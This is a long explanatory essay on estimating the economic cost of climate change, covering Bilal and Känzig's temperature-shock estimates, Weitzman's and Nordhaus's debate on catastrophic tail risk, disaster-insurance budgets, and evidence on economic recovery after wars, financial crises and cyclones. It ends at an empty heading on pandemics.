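Bilal and Känzig first compared warming with war. Their May 2024 slides describe the losses as similar to those from "fighting a war permanently", and Nature World News (2024) quotes the paper as adding that the war would be fought "domestically". Where a war is fought matters because output grew in Britain and the United States during the Second World War but collapsed in much of occupied Europe. In that version, the losses from warming were equivalent to a permanent 31% fall in consumption, close to the average fall of 32% in countries at war in Barro and Ursúa's data. The comparison therefore means that warming would be as bad as having wartime consumption forever.

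By August 2024, they were comparing the loss to the Great Depression of 1929, "but experienced permanently", instead of to a war. American output per person fell by 29% in the Depression, which is also the lower end of their confidence interval for the loss in 2100. Their central estimate of 53% is nearly twice as large, which fits Bilal's remark that the loss is "twice as big". But the 53% is a shortfall from baseline, while the 29% is a fall from peak to trough. If American output per person would otherwise have grown by 2% a year, it was about 34% below baseline in 1933, and the estimated loss from warming is about 1.6 times as large.

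Measured by consumption, the comparison with the Depression if anything understates the cost of warming. American consumption fell by 21% in the Depression, which left it about 27% below a 2% growth trend. Bilal and Känzig estimate that the loss from warming is equivalent to a permanent 35% cut in consumption, about ten times what countries would lose by ending all foreign trade.

Bilal says that people in 2100 might still be richer than people today, so they would not necessarily live like Americans in 1933. At 2% annual growth, their income would be about twice today's even after a 53% loss, and almost the same as today's after a 77% loss, the upper end of the confidence interval.

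Warming would also feel different from the Depression, which put about a quarter of American workers out of their jobs within four years. In Bilal and Känzig's model, everyone keeps working but earns less than they would have without warming, a loss that many might never notice.

Bilal and Känzig estimate that world income per person would already be more than 20% higher if the planet had not warmed since 1960. Growth would have averaged about 2.2% a year instead of 1.85%. They argue that losses on this scale have gone unnoticed because the difference in any one year is small compared with the effects of recessions and oil shocks. Growth did slow after the early 1970s, but economists have usually attributed that to other causes, such as slower technical progress. If Bilal and Känzig are right, warming caused much of the slowdown.

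### Few independent observations

The planet has only one average temperature each year, so including 173 countries in the data improves the estimate of how output responded to each shock but does not add more shocks. Sixty years of data contain only about ten separate six-year periods over which to measure how a loss builds up.

The economist Eben Lazarus discussed Bilal and Känzig's paper at a conference in June 2024. He repeated their calculation for total world output, leaving out one year at a time. The result depended noticeably on a cold shock in the 1960s, which came before years of strong growth, and on a warm shock that came before the recession of the early 1980s. When he used only data from after 1980, the effect was about half as large in the world data but did not shrink in the country data. Lazarus concluded that the size of the estimate was not fully established, but that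 the paper had moved his own view toward it.

In the published version, Bilal and Känzig partly answer this. They extended their data back to 1860 and found similar effects in 1860–1928 and 1940–2019. They also left out each year in turn, and no single year changed the result much. One of those years was 1940, which was unusually warm and came six years before the slump of 1946. The end of war production, not the weather, caused that slump.

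The longer record makes it less likely that the whole effect is a coincidence, but it leaves the size of the effect uncertain, with a confidence interval of 6% to 30%. Bilal and Känzig also acknowledge that results for shorter periods are stable only if they adjust for recessions, oil prices and interest rates.

### El Niño and economic crises

Several strong El Niños happened close to economic crises. The one in 1972–1973 came just before the first oil crisis, the one in 1982–1983 overlapped with the Latin American debt crisis, and the one in 1997–1998 overlapped with the Asian financial crisis. If warm years preceded economic downturns by chance, the method would wrongly attribute the losses to heat.

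Bilal and Känzig reply that their results barely change when they adjust for El Niño or volcanic eruptions, or use different economic controls. Leaving out the adjustment for recessions makes the estimated damage smaller, if anything. They also find that past economic conditions do not predict temperature shocks. Booms raise emissions, but an ordinary yearly change in emissions moves the temperature by only about 0.005°C, compared with natural swings of around 0.1°C.

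These checks deal well with crises already under way when the temperature rose, but not with a crisis that begins two or three years later for unrelated reasons, because the method counts any later fall in output as a possible effect of the heat. Bilal and Känzig can't simply adjust for later recessions either. If heat helps cause recessions, the adjustment would remove part of the damage they are trying to measure.

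A better test uses temperatures averaged over areas larger than a country but smaller than the planet. These areas have different shocks in the same year, so Bilal and Känzig can subtract everything that affected the whole world, including any crisis. They report broadly similar results. This is probably their strongest reply, although it appears in an appendix.

### Small shocks scaled up

Bilal and Känzig estimate the effect of temperature shocks of 0.1–0.2°C and use it to predict the effect of 2°C, a change at least ten times as large. This assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change in temperature. They argue that panel studies of local temperature make the same assumption, and that larger shocks in their data have proportionally larger effects. Unusually cool years also raise output by about as much as unusually warm ones lower it.

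Bilal and Känzig's data can only show that the effect of warming is proportional up to about 0.3°C. Assuming that it stays proportional up to 2°C is a larger extrapolation than most panel studies make, because a single country's temperature varies much more from year to year than the planet's. As Bilal and Känzig recognize, the error could go either way. Tipping points would make 2°C worse than they predict, and large-scale adaptation would make it less bad.

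### Sudden shocks and slow warming

The temperature shocks are surprises by definition, whereas people can anticipate most of global warming. A city has to rebuild after a freak flood, but if it expects a flood every few years, it can build a barrier or move its power station uphill.

Bilal and Känzig's growth model partly allows for this, since households know the path of future warming and adjust their saving. This adjustment makes the loss about a fifth larger than the direct estimate, because lower productivity discourages investment over the long run. The results are almost the same when Bilal and Känzig change what people in the model expect after a temperature shock.

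But people in the model can adjust only through saving. They can't move to a cooler region, switch crops or install air conditioning. Bilal and Känzig argue that such changes have made little difference so far, because a degree of warming seems to have done about as much harm in recent decades as it did before 1929. They say their estimate is an upper limit on the damage if people adapt much more in the future.

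The historical evidence that adaptation does little to reduce the damage is weaker than it looks. The estimates are so imprecise that adaptation could have cut the damage by a third without showing up in the data. People in the past also had little reason to adapt to small, brief changes in global temperature, which they could not predict and mostly did not know about.

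## The case that a small chance of disaster matters most

Bilal and Känzig argue that warming will probably be very expensive, but Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that preventing it could be worth a great deal even if warming will probably do little economic damage. People similarly insure their houses against fire, though most houses never burn down, and they pay more for the policy than the average loss from fire. On this view, climate policy should not start from a best estimate of 4% or even 20% of output, because much of the harm worth worrying about comes from outcomes that will probably never happen.

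### How a 1% chance can outweigh the other 99%

Suppose warming has a 99% chance of costing 3% of consumption and a 1% chance of costing far more. The average loss hardly depends on the size of the larger loss. It is 3.5% if the larger loss is half of consumption and 4% if it is nearly all of it.

The answer changes if each further loss hurts more than the last. Economists represent this with η, which also appears in the Ramsey rule and here measures aversion to risk. Well-being at consumption c is c^(1−η) / (1−η), or −1/c when η is 2. A dollar is then worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 100 times as much to people who have lost 90% of it. The table shows the certain loss that would be as bad as the gamble.

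| Loss in the 1% case | Average loss | Equivalent certain loss, η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 3.9% | 5% | 11% | 30% |
| 99% | 4.0% | 7% | 51% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 4.0% | 9% | 91% | 99% |

A 1% chance of losing half of consumption adds little to the harm in the central case. But if η is 2 and the loss is 90%, that 1% chance accounts for about three times as much harm as the other 99% of cases. If the loss is 99%, it accounts for more than 30 times as much. So the argument holds only if the disaster is far worse than the Great Depression, and even worse than Germany's collapse at the end of the Second World War.

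A milder version of the argument doesn't depend on such extremes. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, estimates that outcomes the IPCC would call "extremely unlikely", meaning a chance of 5% or less, account for around half or more of the expected loss of well-being from warming. He points out that most risks people insure against, including car crashes, are also extremely unlikely by that definition.

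### The dismal theorem

In the table, the equivalent loss keeps growing as the bad case gets worse. It stops growing only if the probability of disaster shrinks fast enough as disasters get worse. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" gives conditions under which the probability shrinks too slowly and the expected loss is infinite.

The first condition is a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls much more slowly than in a thin-tailed distribution such as the normal bell curve, where they quickly become too rare to matter. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, illustrated the difference with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He fitted one curve of each kind to the same two probabilities, a 50% chance of more than 3°C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C.

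| Chance that a doubling brings more than | 4.5°C | 6°C | 10°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat tail (Pareto distribution) | 15% | 6% | 1.4% |
| Thin tail (normal distribution) | 15% | 2% | 0.00007% |

The two curves match for moderate warming, where there is evidence. They differ by a factor of 20,000 at 10°C, and there is almost no evidence about warming that large.

Weitzman also had a general reason to expect fat tails. If future growth follows a bell curve of unknown width, people have to estimate the width from limited past observations, and they can't rule out that it is much wider than it looks. Averaging over all the possible widths produces a Student-t distribution, which has a fat tail. More observations thin the tail but never make it thin in the technical sense, because the past contains few disasters.

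The second condition is that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction x of today's level is proportional to x^k, so that a small k means a fat tail. When η is above 1, the harm at that level is proportional to x^−(η−1). The expected harm is finite only if

k > η − 1.

If k is smaller, the harm grows faster than the probability falls as consumption, x, approaches zero. In Weitzman's version, the fat tail applies to the logarithm of consumption, so the probability falls more slowly than any power of x, and no k is large enough to offset the growing harm. Taken literally, this result implies that people should give up nearly everything they have today to guarantee their descendants a little more.

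Weitzman did not recommend that. He put a floor under consumption, a level at which society dies, and tied it to how much people would pay to avoid ruin. Let V be that price, in years of consumption per unit of probability. If V is 100, for example, people would give up 0.1% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of ruin. The floor, as a fraction of today's consumption, is then

[1 + (η − 1)V]^(−1/(η−1)).

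People seem to place a V of roughly 100 on their own lives, which, with η at 2, puts the floor at 1% of today's consumption. Weitzman thought V should be much higher for civilization. At a V of 1,000, society would give up 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ended life, compared with 33% at a V of 100. Nobody knows the right V, yet it affects the answer more than most of the quantities that climate economists argue about, including the discount rate.

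### Nordhaus's objections

Nordhaus accepted the mathematics but thought its conditions rarely hold. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagined an asteroid that might destroy humanity unless governments spent $10 trillion to deflect it. If the value of a dollar has no upper limit, they should pay even if the chance of a collision is one in 10²⁰. Nobody would, so he concluded that people regard extinction as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. If the value of a dollar has an upper limit, the expected loss is finite even with a fat tail, and a thin tail can sometimes justify more spending than a fat one.

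This objection is valid against the infinite result, but Weitzman's floor already limits the value of preventing the asteroid strike. Even if V is 1,000, removing a one-in-ten-billion chance of extinction is worth only a ten-millionth of a year's consumption, or around $10 million for the whole world.

Nordhaus also disputed Weitzman's temperature estimates. Weitzman had looked at 22 studies of climate sensitivity and found that they typically gave a 5% chance of it exceeding about 7°C. He then added feedbacks such as methane from thawing soils, which raised his estimates to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these numbers "wildly uncertain". Nordhaus replied that combining independent studies should narrow the uncertainty, and that averaging their extremes discards this information. He argued from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core records that sensitivity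 could not be much above 12°C. Such a limit rules out an infinite loss if the damage at 12°C is finite.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) replied that most of the 22 studies were rival models rather than repeated measurements of the same thing, so pooling them would create false confidence. Later evidence supports Nordhaus on this point. The IPCC's 2021 report gave a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C, leaving roughly a 5% chance of anything higher. Refitting Weitzman's fat-tailed curve to that figure lowers the chance of more than 10°C from 1.4% to about 0.2%.

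Nordhaus also tested the theorem against economic history, measuring how much output per person fell over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It fell by at least 15% in 11% of the periods, and by more than half in 1.1%. He estimated that k, the measure of how thin the tail is, was 4.2 for all falls of at least 15% and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Taking 3 as a typical value of k, he concluded that the theorem would hold only if η were at least 4, which implies more risk aversion than he thought people normally have.

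That margin is thin, because with k at 2.4 the limit on η drops to 3.4, just above the 3.3 that Barro uses in his work on disasters. But the most extreme observations all come from one country, Liberia, during its civil wars. A country that collapses can also get food and loans from abroad, whereas a collapse of the whole world economy would leave nobody to help. We can therefore learn little from national history about the worst that warming could do.

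Nordhaus's last objection was that the theorem leaves out policy. Even if the expected loss is infinite, a government should care only about the part it can change. *Once In A Centillion Years*, a Chicago Policy Review article summarizing Nordhaus's *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), says governments can also learn and respond. If the planet turns out to be heading for 10°C of warming, people will know decades in advance.

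Weitzman doubted that a warning would help much, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long. If its concentration reached 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, it would still be around 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years, compared with 280 before industrialization. He thought relying on a later correction was based more on faith than on evidence, since nobody had a workable way to remove the gas on a large scale.

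Weitzman's main reply was that infinity was a "side show". Anyone can remove it by capping the value of a dollar, limiting the temperature or cutting off the tail, but the result then depends on where they put the limit. He added that Nordhaus's DICE model uses the same kind of well-being function that Nordhaus criticized in the theorem. Weitzman also conceded that the worst outcomes will probably never happen, but compared them to nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, which was worth trying hard to avoid even though it did not occur.

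Nordhaus is right that nobody has shown that climate change meets the theorem's conditions, but Weitzman's narrower claim still holds. A model that leaves out extreme outcomes can't show that they are unimportant. This is a reason to cut emissions faster, but as Weitzman admitted, it doesn't determine how much to spend.

### From wartime losses to a climate budget

Barro (2013), in *Environmental Protection, Rare Disasters, and Discount Rates*, tried to put a figure on the insurance without assuming disasters worse than those in the historical record. He used an updated version of his and Ursúa's list, in which the average fall is still 21% and the yearly chance of a disaster is 4%. None of the disasters on the list had an environmental cause, but he assumed that a quarter of the 4%, or 1% a year, was the risk of an environmental disaster that people had so far been lucky to escape. He also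 assumed that these disasters would be as large as past wars and depressions, and that the losses would be permanent.

Spending money on the environment lowers the risk in his model, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. If a government spends a fraction τ of GDP, the yearly chance of disaster is

q(τ) = q(0) × e^(−λτ),

where q(0) is 1% and λ measures how well the spending works. With λ at 10, spending 1% of GDP lowers the yearly chance by about a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%. The government chooses the τ at which the last dollar spent is worth as much in lower risk as it costs in lost consumption.

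| Cut in yearly risk from spending 1% of GDP | Best spending, share of GDP | Yearly risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 8% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 10% (λ = 10) | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| 14% (λ = 15) | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| 18% (λ = 20) | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| 39% (λ = 50) | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| 63% (λ = 100) | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Spending therefore ranges from nothing to about 4% of GDP a year. It falls again at the bottom of the table because very effective policies need less money. If λ is 20, people would be willing to give up 2.4% of GDP for the chance to buy this protection at the best level, after allowing for its cost.

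Barro then varied his assumptions one at a time, keeping λ at 20.

| Change from the main case | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2% |
| Risk aversion of 5 instead of 3.3 | 7.2% |
| Disasters 10% larger | 5.4% |
| Time preference of 3% a year instead of 4.4% | 6.3% |
| Yearly risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 0.7% |

The second row complicates the argument between Stern and Nordhaus. In Barro's model, more risk-averse people expect a higher return on their investments, which raises the discount rate, but they still spend more on protection. A high market return is therefore a weak argument against acting if it mostly reflects fear of disasters. Barro also thought Stern had weakened his own case by setting η at 1, which assumes too little aversion to risk.

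The last row shows that halving the yearly risk cuts the budget by more than 80%, and we can't tell from history which risk is right. If each country's experience counted separately, a 1% risk would almost certainly have produced some environmental disasters by now. But Barro argued that a climate disaster would hit most countries together, so the record is closer to a single series of 142 years, in which a 1% risk would have had about a 24% chance of producing no disasters. He admitted that he could not tell whether a λ of 10 was "roughly correct or way too big or way too small".

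His main case also assumes more damage on average than it appears to. A 1% yearly chance of permanently losing 21% of output adds up to an average loss of about 15% after 75 years, more than three times the 4.4% that DICE-2023 projects for 2100. With a 0.5% yearly chance, the average loss is about 8%. Part of the large budget therefore comes from high average damage, not from aversion to risk. If economies recovered from environmental disasters, as they partly do from wars, the budget would shrink.

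### What people would pay to limit any catastrophe

Barro counted disasters in historical records. In *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes*, Pindyck and Wang (2013) inferred how often investors and households seem to expect them. They built a model of an economy in which sudden shocks destroy some of its capital (machines, buildings and skills). They chose the frequency and size of the shocks so that the model matched data on growth, investment and financial returns.

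They estimate that a shock destroying at least 15% of the capital stock has slightly less than a 2% chance of occurring in any year and a more than 50% chance of occurring within 50 years. That is close to the frequency Barro found for 15% falls in GDP. People would accept a permanent consumption tax of about 7% if it guaranteed that no shock could destroy more than 15% of the capital stock.

The 7% is the most that people would pay for complete protection against large shocks of every kind, including wars and financial crises. Climate policy could remove only some of that risk, so people would pay less than 7% for it. Barro's 4% therefore seems high for a single threat, unless warming makes up a large part of the total danger.

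### Why catastrophes compete with each other

Weitzman listed several other threats that might deserve the same treatment as warming, including pandemics, asteroids, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems. He said that these did not reduce the need to take the small chance of catastrophic warming seriously. But in 2015, the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed that other threats can change how much a society should spend on the climate.

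They considered seven possible catastrophes and made rough guesses at the frequency, size and prevention cost of each. The table gives their figures with η at 2. The last two columns are permanent shares of consumption, and the final one shows what people would pay to remove that threat with the other six still in place.

| Catastrophe | Yearly chance | Average loss | Cost of preventing it | Willingness to pay |
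|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 2% | 17% | 2% | 15.9% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 4% | 6% | 3% | 8.6% |
| Floods | 17% | 1% | 2% | 6.1% |
| Storms | 14% | 1% | 2% | 5.1% |
| Climate change | 0.4% | 20% | 4% | 4.8% |
| Bioterrorism | 4% | 3% | 3% | 4.7% |
| Earthquakes | 3% | 1% | 1% | 1.1% |

Each of the seven projects passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, because people would pay more for it than it costs, so a government that judged them one at a time would approve them all. But the amounts in the last column add up to 46% of consumption, while people would pay only 34% to remove all seven threats together.

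Two things cause the difference. Paying to prevent one catastrophe leaves people with less to spend, so the next sacrifice hurts more. And once they have removed some threats, they can expect a richer future, so protecting a further slice of it matters less. When η is 2, the best set of projects is the one that gives the highest value of

[1 + sum of w / (1 − w)] × product of (1 − τ),

where w is the willingness to pay for each project in the set and τ is its cost. The first part measures the benefit of a safer future, and the second measures what is left after paying for it.

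Preventing every threat except climate change and earthquakes gives 1.285. Also preventing climate change lowers this to 1.276, and preventing earthquakes too lowers it to 1.273. With the other five threats gone, people would pay only 3.4% of consumption to prevent a climate catastrophe. Preventing it costs 4%, so the project now makes them worse off, although it looked worthwhile alone.

This does not show that governments should ignore warming. Climate change would make the list if the climate project cost 3% instead of 4%. It would also make the list if η were 4, while storms and bioterrorism would drop off. Greater risk aversion favors the climate project because a climate catastrophe is the rarest of the seven and has the largest average loss. The two economists chose the numbers mainly to show how the rule works, and nobody can measure the yearly chance of a mega-virus or a climate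 catastrophe with much confidence. Their main calculation also assumes that each threat is either removed entirely or left alone, but governments can cut emissions by any amount.

The method itself is harder to dismiss, because it applies to any set of projects large enough to change how rich a society is. An estimate of the best budget against one threat, like Barro's, leaves out the other threats competing for the same money.

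The 2015 calculation also counted only lost consumption. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck later added deaths by converting them into an equivalent loss of consumption, based on what people pay to reduce their own risk of dying. They found that avoiding major pandemics is worth 10% or more of consumption every year. A threat that kills many people can therefore rank far higher than it would if only lost output were counted. Where climate change ranks depends partly on how many people its worst outcomes would kill.

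## Whether economies recover from catastrophes

In his budget for preventing environmental disasters, Barro assumed that their damage would be permanent. Whether damage is permanent affects how bad any catastrophe is. In the first section's example, a three-year war that cut income by 27% was about seven times as bad if the country never returned to its baseline.

"Recovery" can mean returning to the prewar level of income or catching up with the baseline, the path income would have followed without the war. Suppose a war leaves a country's income 31% below the baseline, and the country then goes back to growing at its old rate of 2% a year. Its income passes the prewar level after 16 years, and many people would then say that the economy had recovered, but income stays 31% below the baseline. To reach the baseline within 15 years, the country would have to grow by 4.6% a year. Climate losses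 are measured against a baseline, so a fair comparison depends on how often countries have caught up completely.

### Why destruction can speed up growth

Under standard growth theory, bombed economies should catch up. In the production formula that DICE uses, destroying half of a country's machines and buildings lowers output by only 19%, because the workers and their skills remain. Capital also becomes scarce, which raises the return on a new machine by about 62%, so people invest more and the economy grows unusually fast until they have rebuilt what they lost.

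The prediction that economies recover fails if the destruction leaves people too poor to save. They then can't rebuild, so they stay poor, which economists call a poverty trap. War can also change a country's institutions, for better or worse, and the theory does not predict which.

### Countries and cities that caught up

The best-known evidence of full recovery is Organski and Kugler's *The Costs of Major Wars* (1977). It compared countries' power after major wars, measured mainly by total output, with their prewar trends in 32 cases. Winners and neutral countries ended up close to their prewar trends. Losers fell far behind at first but caught up within 15 to 20 years. Kenny's chart of German income since 1850, published by the Center for Global Development, likewise shows income falling steeply in both world wars and returning to trend after each.

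But the prewar trend is only an estimate of what would have happened without the war. The countries that lost the Second World War caught up during the 1950s and 1960s, when almost every rich country grew unusually fast. They could have returned to their prewar trends and still been poorer than if they had entered that boom undamaged.

Comparing places within one country avoids part of this problem, because they all share the same national boom. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) compares cities in Japan, where American bombing destroyed almost half of the buildings in 66 cities and killed 300,000 people. Some of these cities lost as much as half of their population as people died or fled. About 80% of the 303 cities in the data, including Kyoto, were almost untouched.

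Davis and Weinstein assumed that a fraction ρ of any shock to a city's share of the population survives until the next period. Leaving out other influences, this means that

growth after the war = (ρ − 1) × growth during the war.

ρ is 1 if the damage is permanent, in which case wartime losses don't predict later growth, and 0 if cities later regain everything they lost. They used each city's deaths and destroyed buildings per person to isolate the part of wartime growth due to bombing. The estimate of ρ − 1 for the period up to 1960 was −1.05, so the typical city had fully regained its relative size within 15 years. After adjusting for prewar growth, they found that cities had made up three-quarters of the loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965.

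Government aid explains little of this recovery. Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew by 55–96% between 1947 and 1960, and aid contributed less than one percentage point of that growth. Returning refugees explain more, since only 1% of residents had died in the average city with casualties. But by the same data, the atomic bombs killed about a fifth of Hiroshima's residents and a twelfth of Nagasaki's, and both cities still returned to their prewar growth trends. In a later study of 114 cities, Davis and Weinstein found that cities typically even regained the same industries they had before.

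These studies measure each city's share of a national total, so they cannot detect a loss that all of Japan shared. Japan's output per person had halved by the end of the war and did not regain its wartime peak until the mid-1950s.

Recovery also depends on the kind of country doing the rebuilding. *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, an article on the Tokyo firebombing, describes a study by Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm (2004) that found a similar recovery in West German cities but not in East German ones. The same air forces had bombed both, but East Germany had a different economic system.

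### Vietnam and Laos

Vietnam is a harder test of recovery because it was one of the world's poorest countries and seemed likely to fall into a poverty trap. *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (Miguel and Roland, 2011) uses American military records for 584 districts. About 70% of the bombs, missiles and rockets fell on a tenth of the districts. In Quang Tri, the worst-hit province, only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing.

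American commanders did not choose targets at random, so simply comparing heavily and lightly bombed districts could confuse the reasons for the bombing with its effects. Miguel and Roland therefore estimated the effects using each district's distance from the 17th parallel, where Cold War negotiators had drawn the border between North and South Vietnam. Districts near the border suffered much more bombing, for reasons that had little to do with their economic prospects.

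By this method, an average amount of bombing, compared with none, raised the poverty rate in 1999 by 0.8 percentage points, when the overall rate was 41%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 3.5. The study also found no lasting harm to literacy, electricity supply or population density. Heavily bombed provinces seem to have been somewhat poorer in the early 1990s, but consumption there then grew faster, by about one percentage point a year for a province with average bombing. Extra government investment in the 1980s probably helped.

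Miguel and Roland published a correction in 2023 after other researchers noticed that the original maps placed every district about two degrees too far north. Their main findings barely changed.

As in Japan, comparing bombed districts with other districts cannot measure what the war cost the whole country. Miguel and Roland point out that income per person in 2005 was about $3,300 in Vietnam, $8,700 in Thailand and $16,500 in Malaysia. Vietnam's central planning accounts for some of that gap, but the side that introduced it won the war, so the war contributed to that part of the gap too. The finding that bombed districts caught up with others is therefore consistent with a large and lasting national loss.

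In an earlier working paper, Miguel and Roland concluded only that local recovery "can be rapid under certain conditions". Neighboring Laos may have lacked those conditions. American aircraft dropped about one bomb there every eight minutes for nine years, and around a third failed to explode. *Collateral Damage* (Valencia Caicedo and Riaño, 2020) divided the country into 2,216 squares and estimated income from satellite images of lights at night. Nearly 50 years after the war, a square with one standard deviation more bombing had about 9.3% less GDP per person, and the bombed areas were still growing more slowly than the rest.

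Valencia Caicedo and Riaño trace much of the war's lasting damage in Laos to unexploded bombs, which still kill farmers and make land dangerous to use. People who were young when the bombing began also got about 5% less schooling than average. Vietnam is an imperfect comparison because it has many unexploded bombs too, and Miguel and Roland lacked complete data on them. The most heavily bombed parts of Laos also lay along remote supply routes and might have stayed poor anyway, although Valencia Caicedo and Riaño adjust for altitude, terrain and distance from the border.

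### Crises that leave lasting losses

Financial crises seem to have longer-lasting effects than many wars, even though they destroy no factories. In *Growth Dynamics*, Cerra and Saxena (2008) estimated how far output in rich, developing and formerly communist countries departed from its expected path after different kinds of crisis. Output partly rebounded after civil wars, but did not rebound significantly after financial crises or some kinds of political crisis. Ten years after a banking crisis, output was still about 7.5% below its expected path, and ten years after a currency crisis it was about 4% below. The economist Chris Blattman noted that when a country had both at once, the loss was about three times as large as after a currency crisis alone.

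Growth theory offers a partial explanation. A banking crisis leaves machines intact, so there is no shortage of capital to attract investors. But the size of the loss is uncertain, because Cerra and Saxena also found that people had been too optimistic about growth before financial crises. If a country was growing faster than it could sustain, a trend drawn through the boom years overstates what it would have produced without the crisis, and so overstates the loss.

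In *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, Teulings and Zubanov tested Cerra and Saxena's result with a method that makes fewer assumptions about how growth behaves over time. In 99 countries between 1974 and 2001, an average banking crisis lowered output by about 10%, with little sign of recovery. This supports the result for banking crises.

Their finding that civil wars lowered output by about 3% after ten years did not hold up as well. Mueller (2012) showed in *Growth Dynamics*, a comment on their paper, that their coding of the wars misrepresented the effect on output. With the coding corrected, the average civil war lowered output by 18%, more than any other type of crisis they studied.

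In the 2013 study of 24 countries cited earlier, Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues estimated how much of the damage from the largest disasters is permanent. Most of their cases are the world wars and the Depression. They model each country's consumption as a long-run path plus a temporary gap, and allow a disaster to change both. In a typical disaster, consumption falls by about 30% over six years and then recovers half of that fall, which leaves a permanent loss of around 15%.

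This may not contradict the complete recoveries that Organski and Kugler found, because the two studies use different baselines, and nobody can observe which is right. Nakamura and colleagues allow a country's normal growth rate to change after 1946 and again after 1973. Some of the rapid growth that Organski and Kugler would count as catching up therefore becomes part of a faster trend that might have arrived without the war.

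The cost of a catastrophe depends heavily on how fully the economy recovers. With well-being discounted at 2% a year, a 30% gap that opens over six years and closes completely over the next ten is as bad as a permanent cut of about 5%. If the gap closes only halfway, it is as bad as a permanent cut of about 16%. Assuming halfway recovery, a typical disaster on Barro and Ursúa's list does more harm than most published estimates attribute to warming, but about half as much as the 35% that Bilal and Känzig estimate.

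### Cyclones

Wars and bank failures are distant relatives of the harm that warming does. Tropical cyclones are much closer, and climate scientists expect warming to change how often they occur and how strong they are. Hsiang and Jina (2014), in *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth*, set out to test four ideas about what happens to a country's income after a natural disaster:

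- Growth speeds up, because rebuilding creates demand and brings in aid.
- Income falls at first but ends up above its old trend, because people replace old equipment with better equipment.
- Income falls and then returns to its old trend.
- Income falls below its old trend and stays there.

Earlier researchers had mostly relied on reported deaths and damage, but these depend on how rich and well governed a country is, which also affects its growth. Hsiang and Jina instead used weather records and storm physics to reconstruct the winds from about 6,700 cyclones worldwide between 1950 and 2008. They averaged the wind over each country's area and compared its growth in the years before and after a storm, adjusting for the country's own trend, worldwide events and earlier storms.

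Each extra meter per second of average wind lowered income per person by 0.37% twenty years later. A 90th-percentile storm year, about 20 meters per second, lowered it by 7.4%, or nearly four years of typical growth. The loss grew by roughly half a percentage point a year for about fifteen years, and income had not rebounded by the twentieth year. Rich and poor countries showed the same pattern. The effect disappeared when Hsiang and Jina reassigned the storms to the wrong years or countries, so coincidental trends are unlikely to explain it.

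Such a loss is easy to miss because an average country's income grows by about 50% in twenty years, and would still grow by about 39% after a storm of this size. But cyclones hit the same places repeatedly. If no loss is ever made up, five such storms would leave a country's income about 32% below what it would have been without them.

Hsiang and Jina compared their estimates with published ones for other crises. The main entries are in the table below.

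| Event | Fall in income per person | Years after the event |
|---|---|---|
| Civil war | 3.0% | 10 |
| Cyclone exposure, one standard deviation | 3.6% | 20 |
| Currency crisis | 4.0% | 10 |
| Weaker legal limits on a country's leaders | 4.0% | 10 |
| Cyclone exposure, 90th percentile | 7.4% | 20 |
| Banking crisis | 7.5% | 10 |
| Severe financial crisis | 9.0% | 2 |
| Cyclone exposure, 99th percentile | 14.9% | 20 |

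A short notice from the Climate Impact Lab, the research group both belong to, describes a strong cyclone and a banking crisis as "pretty much a tie". The ranking is rougher than that suggests, because it mixes losses after two years with losses after twenty. It also uses Cerra and Saxena's figure for civil wars. Using Mueller's 18% instead would move civil war from the top row to the bottom, with a larger loss than even the worst 1% of cyclone years.

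The paper's simulations are harder to believe than its main estimate. Hsiang and Jina calculated how fast countries would have grown without cyclones, and found that differences in exposure should have made China grow 6.2 percentage points a year faster than the Philippines. The actual difference was 5.6 points, so taken literally, storms explain more than the whole gap and China's market reforms explain none of it. Hsiang and Jina warn readers to treat these simulations with caution, and the result suggests that adding up many permanent losses overstates the total, perhaps because some of the damage fades.

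Eduardo Cavallo and colleagues (2013) reached a quite different conclusion in *Catastrophic Natural Disasters and Economic Growth*. They compared countries after large disasters with weighted averages of similar countries that had none. Only the very largest disasters had a lasting effect on output, and in those cases, Iran and Nicaragua, a revolution had followed. However, they ranked disasters by the share of the population killed, the sort of measure Hsiang and Jina were trying to avoid. Kenny also mentions a survey of many studies, which found lasting harm overall, especially in poorer countries, but warned that journals may have favored studies that found an effect.

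Hsiang and Jina's physical measure of storms is better than counting deaths, so their finding that economies do not rebound quickly is fairly convincing. The size of the loss after twenty years is less certain, because a slightly different estimate of a country's trend would change it considerably.

Even an estimate that includes permanent losses puts the extra cost of future warming at a modest $9.7 trillion in present value, or 13.8% of one year's world GDP, at a 5% discount rate. If output grows by 2% a year, that equals about 0.4% of output in every future year. The cost varies widely between countries, and is 83% of one year's GDP for the Philippines and 6% for the United States.

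### Pandemics and the Black Death

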